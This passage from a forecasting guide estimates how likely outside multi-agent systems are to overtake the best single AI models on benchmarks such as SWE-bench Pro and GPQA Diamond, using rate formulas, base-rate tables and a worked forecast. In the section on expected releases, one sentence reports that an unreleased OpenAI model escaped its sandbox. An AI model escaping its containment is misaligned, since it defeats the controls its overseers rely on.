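
*P* = 1 − e^(−λ*t*).

A question about who leads on a particular day also has to allow for losses. Let *a* be the overtaking rate, *b* the loss rate and *P* the chance that an outside system is ahead. Overtakings raise *P* in proportion to the chance that outsiders are behind, and losses lower it in proportion to the chance that they are ahead:

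d*P*/d*t* = *a*(1 − *P*) − *bP*.

Starting from behind, the solution is

*P* = *a*/(*a* + *b*) × (1 − e^(−(*a* + *b*)*t*)).

With *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.33, the formulas give a 29% chance that an outside system overtakes at any time within one month and a 25% chance that one is in the lead at the end of it. For six months, the chances are 87% and 50%. With longer deadlines, the chance of an overtaking keeps rising towards 100%, while the chance of a lead on the date levels off at *a*/(*a* + *b*), the long-run share of time that outside systems spend in front.

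If an outside system already leads, its chance of being ahead on the date starts at 100% and falls towards the same level:

*P* = *a*/(*a* + *b*) + *b*/(*a* + *b*) × e^(−(*a* + *b*)*t*).

### Correcting for small samples

Suppose outside systems have taken the lead three times in a total of six months spent trailing. The observed rate is 0.5 a month, and the simple formula gives 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%, for the next month. But three events are compatible with a wide range of true rates. The formula also fails when there have been no events, because it gives a probability of zero however short the record is.

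A common correction is to add half an event to the count. This raises the rate in the example to 3.5/6 and the probability to 44%. The next step is to average the probability over all the rates that the data allow, weighted by how plausible each is. If those rates follow a gamma distribution, which is the usual choice for event rates, the average is

*P* = 1 − (*T*/(*T* + *t*))^(*k* + ½).

For three events in six months, this is 1 − (6/7)^3.5, or about 42%. Averaging over the range of rates lowers the figure slightly because doubling a rate less than doubles the probability, so high rates raise the figure less than low rates reduce it. With no events in six months, the corrected formula gives 7% for the next month instead of zero.

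Adding half an event is a convention, and the choice matters when data are scarce. Adding a whole event instead would have given 46%. With 14 events in the record, the same change would shift the result by only about one percentage point.

### The starting probabilities

These are the counts for each comparison up to 5 December 2026. The frontier comparison includes models that only selected partners could use or that a laboratory had announced but not released.

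| Test and comparison | Overtakings | Months behind | Losses | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, pool | 14 results | 25.4 in total | – | – |
| Software, public | 6 | 17.8 | 4 | 12.3 |
| Software, frontier | 5 | 24.4 | 3 | 5.6 |
| GPQA Diamond, pool | 5 results | 36.5 in total | – | – |
| GPQA Diamond, public or frontier | 1 | 29 | 0 | 7.2 |

The pool comparison counts new results instead of tracking a lead, because a system that has beaten its own strongest member keeps that result when someone else releases a new model. Each pool row shows the number of new results in which an outside system beat its best known member, divided by all the months since the first relevant date. Two of the five GPQA results come from tests of weak models that used the full question set or didn't state a subset.

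On GPQA, the counts are the same for the public and frontier comparisons. Single models led for about 29 months until the Fugu beta passed them in April 2026, and outside systems have been narrowly ahead since.

The next table gives the corrected probabilities. The ranges in brackets show the simple formula's results across the middle 80% of plausible rates. All figures for the public and frontier comparisons assume that a single model leads at the start.

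| Test and comparison | Any time in 1 month | Any time in 3 months | Any time in 6 months | On the date, after 1, 3 and 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, pool | 43% (32–54%) | 80% (69–90%) | 95% (90–99%) | – |
| Software, public | 30% (18–43%) | 64% (45–81%) | 85% (70–96%) | 26%, 44%, 49% |
| Software, frontier | 20% (11–30%) | 47% (29–65%) | 70% (50–88%) | 15%, 24%, 26% |
| GPQA Diamond, pool | 14% (7–21%) | 35% (21–51%) | 57% (37–76%) | – |
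| GPQA Diamond, public or frontier | 5% (1–10%) | 14% (3–28%) | 25% (6–48%) | 5%, 13%, 22% |

The on-the-date figures are less certain than the others because they depend on two rates. For software and the public comparison, the six-month figure is 49%, with a range of about 31 to 69%.

The pool figures for software are probably too high for 2027. Eleven of the 14 results came between October 2024 and early August 2025, when many small companies were competing on SWE-bench Verified. The other three came in the 16 months since then. Based on those 16 months alone, the probability of a new result within three months is 45% instead of 80%. The GPQA pool figures are probably too low, because researchers publish many small voting experiments that never reach a leaderboard and the count surely misses some of them.

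GPQA's other row also needs care, because an outside system already leads. A forecast of whether one will be ahead in six months should therefore use the formula for cases where an outside system leads at the start, which gives 70%.

### Testing the rates on the latest months

We can test the method by estimating the rates from data before 9 June 2026, when Fable 5 went on sale, and checking how well they predict what came next. Before that date, outside systems overtook models on sale five times in 10.2 months on software tasks. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, they did so twice in 6.5 months, counting from Grok 4's release.

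| Benchmark | Predicted chance of an overtaking by 5 December | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 92% | no, or yes with Blitzy's undated score |
| FrontierSWE | 92% | yes |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 80% | no |

The rates implied 2.6 overtakings on the three benchmarks, but there were only two, or one if Blitzy's score doesn't count. A forecaster who used those rates would have been too confident, and without Blitzy's score would have done worse than someone who answered 50% every time.

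The same method erred in the other direction on GPQA. At the start of 2026, outside systems had gone 25 months without passing the best single model. The corrected formula therefore gave them a 10% chance of doing so in the next six months, but Fugu did so within four.

The slowdown on software tasks may be chance. Multi-agent systems overtook the best single model once in the 7.6 months they spent trailing after 9 June, compared with five times in the 10.2 months they spent trailing before. If the rate had stayed the same throughout, at most one of the six overtakings would fall in the later period about one time in five. The main table uses both periods, so it is already more cautious than the June forecasts.

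Another weakness is the assumption of a constant rate. On software tasks, outside systems overtook the leading single model at a rate of 0.51 a month during the first 60 days of its lead. After that, the rate fell to 0.12 a month, with one overtaking in eight months. Builders seem to try their existing systems on a new model soon after it arrives, and if that doesn't work, they may have nothing else ready. A forecaster should therefore treat an overtaking as less likely once a lead has lasted two months.

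### Adjusting for headroom

Adjusting the rate is better than adjusting the probability. Halving the rate behind a 64% forecast gives 40%, not 32%, because a longer period allows more chances for at least one overtaking.

Headroom has made a large difference on SWE-bench and ARC-AGI-2. Outside systems overtook the best model on sale seven times in ten months when it scored below 75%, but never in 18.4 months when it scored above 75%, apart from Blitzy's undated result on SWE-bench Pro. However, nearly all of the high scores date from late 2025 or later. By then, laboratories were training their models to do much of what scaffolds had added, so reduced headroom explains only part of the decline.

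A single model's high score doesn't rule out a multi-agent system overtaking it. On GPQA, Fugu passed Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had already scored 94.3%. Most forecast questions depend only on whether a system scores higher, so one more correct answer out of 198 is enough. Limited room for improvement is mainly a problem for systems that don't contain the leading model, because they first have to close the whole gap with weaker models.

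Scores on very long tasks have more room to improve. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). So a forecast for that benchmark can stay closer to the table's 64% than a forecast for SWE-bench Pro can.

### Access to the leading model

Outside systems never matched the two software records set by models that customers couldn't use, o3 as first announced and Claude Mythos Preview, so the frontier row is lower than the public one. The two comparisons are closer at the moment. TecAdmin reports that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are both on general sale, and that the restricted Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. A forecast on a frontier question could therefore start nearer to the public figure for now, though a high score for a new restricted model would widen the gap again.

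A multi-agent system from another company can leave out a model that is already commercially available, as Sakana AI's Fugu Ultra v2 did with Fable 5. Price may be one obstacle, though it is now slightly smaller. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, which is 20% less than its predecessor but still more than Fugu itself.

### Expected releases

A new single model can end an outside system's lead, but it also gives outside developers a stronger model to build with. The number of launches is a poor guide to how often either happens. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November, 12 of them in the last six weeks of that period. Only two single models raised the GPQA Diamond record that year.

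A model can lead an overall ranking and still trail on a particular benchmark. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 passed Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. But Anthropic's own results put Carbon ahead on AutomationBench, 53.9% to 51.4%.

Anthropic may release fewer record-breaking models in the next few months. The company recently paused the general release of new frontier models and moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the main stage of training, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay could be extended if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its safety and security work. A model that starts pretraining in January is unlikely to be released by early March.

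Rivals could fill the gap. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describing the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI's recent history is also a reason not to assume that a pause in training means a pause in releases. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 15 days later and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

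No firm dates are available for the next large releases. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the company's next class of models on 1 December but did not say when it would arrive, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). ABP Live's *AI Launches 2027* (2026) describes GPT-7 in 2027 as speculation and reports no announcement from Google of a new model for that year.

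These details matter most when a lead is very small. CollectivIQ leads GPT-6 Astra on GPQA Diamond by 0.1 points, so almost any new single-model record would end that lead. Single models set two records in about 11 months of 2026, or 0.18 a month. Using this as the rate at which outside systems lose the lead cuts the chance of one being ahead in six months from 70% to 42%. The lower figure is more realistic, because the 70% depends on GPT-6 Astra not having taken the lead, and it fell short by only a fraction of a question.

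### How often results appear

The dates in the record are when scores became public, so the rates already include the time builders need to test a system and announce the result. Subtracting Sakana's two weeks of preparation would count that time twice. A forecaster does need to subtract any further delay before the source named in the question shows the score. If a leaderboard takes a month to add results, a three-month question leaves only two months for an overtaking, and the probability falls from 64% to 50%.

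Some sources omit certain results. The public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, for example, never listed Blitzy's. Other sources stop receiving entries when a benchmark falls out of favour. Builders have less to gain from a record on SWE-bench Verified or Pro now that OpenAI supports neither. A new benchmark that laboratories cite in their launch announcements would attract more attempts.

### Question wording

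Several small differences in wording can change a forecast by more than all the adjustments so far.

The starting probability depends most on whether the question counts a laboratory's own parallel mode. Of the last eight single models to set a record on GPQA Diamond, seven were behind a combined system at some point before the next record, and in most cases that system was a laboratory's own. If the question counts such modes, the forecast for the next record-setting model should start at 80% or more, not at the 5 to 25% in the table.

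Counting only multi-agent systems barely changes the rate. It excludes OpenHands and Devin, which were single agents. If we replace OpenHands with CodeStory's Midwit, which passed Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 60 days, and leave out the Claude 2 record that Devin broke, there are five overtakings in 14.5 months, or 0.35 a month.

"Best" can also mean best within a class. Sakana AI reports that its cheaper model, Fugu Max, has the best overall score on six benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, among models in a similar price range. That result would meet the criteria of a question about affordable systems, but not one about the frontier.

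Finally, a system that already leads can't overtake until it has lost the lead. On GPQA Diamond, "Will an outside system be ahead on 1 March?" and "Will an outside system overtake the best single model by 1 March?" therefore have very different answers today. CollectivIQ, an outside system, already leads, so an overtake would require a single model to pass it and an outside system to then pass the best single model, all in under three months.

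### A worked forecast

A forecast might ask whether, between 5 December 2026 and 5 March 2027, a developer other than the laboratories will publish a higher score on SWE-bench Pro for a multi-agent system than that of every single model on sale at the time. Any score the developer publishes counts, but a tie isn't enough.

A single model, Claude Opus 5.5, leads at the start of the forecast period with 89.9%, about five points above Blitzy's 84.95%, the best outside score in the record. The current lead may be larger, because Anthropic considers Fable 5.2 a step above Opus 5.5 on almost everything it tested.

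The base rate should include Blitzy's two unlisted results, because any published score counts. Blitzy was already ahead when Opus 4.5 came out, so the 91 days counted as trailing should be removed, and its later score adds a seventh overtaking. Seven overtakings in 14.8 months give a corrected probability of 75% for an overtaking within three months. This is a little low because the days when Blitzy led Fable 5 should also be removed, but nobody has published the dates.

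The narrower reference class is SWE-bench records above 80%. With Blitzy included, it contains one overtaking in at most 5.9 months, which gives 46%. One event is too little to rely on, and the broad class consists mostly of easier targets, so a forecast of about 60%, halfway between the two classes' estimates, is reasonable.

Single models have now led SWE-bench Pro for more than two months, and on software tasks the overtaking rate after that long has been about a quarter of the rate in the first 60 days. Fewer companies also have a reason to submit. But cutting the rate to a quarter would be too much, because the headroom figures and the age figures both depend on the same few long leads, and applying both in full would count those leads twice. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are also less than a month old, and outside developers may still be building with them. Halving the rate instead lowers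 the probability from 60% to 37%.

The leading models are on sale, so access is no reason to lower the probability further. A system that used Opus 5.5 and removed 15% of its errors, as Fugu Ultra did with Opus 4.8 in June, would score about 91.4%. That would beat Opus 5.5, though perhaps not Fable 5.2. Anthropic's pause on releases gives builders slightly more time before the score to beat rises again, which adds about three percentage points to the probability. Requiring the system to be multi-agent has almost no effect on the probability.

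| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Software record with Blitzy's results, three months | 75% |
| Halfway to the rate for records above 80% | 60% |
| Rate halved for the age of the lead and fewer submissions | 37% |
| Fewer releases expected from Anthropic | 40% |

The final forecast is 40%, with a plausible range of about 20% to 60%. The last three steps are judgements, and another forecaster could defend 30% or 50% from the same record.

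The probability would fall to 25% if the question asked whether a multi-agent system will be ahead on 5 March itself. That figure combines an overtaking rate of 0.17 a month, which corresponds to a 40% chance over three months, with the corrected software loss rate of 0.37 a month.

The forecast should also fall as time passes without a multi-agent system overtaking the best single model. If none has done so by 5 January, two months remain, and the same rate gives a 29% chance. A new outside score of 88% in the meantime would be a reason to raise the forecast. A new single model scoring 95% would be a reason to lower it, unless builders could use that model straight away.
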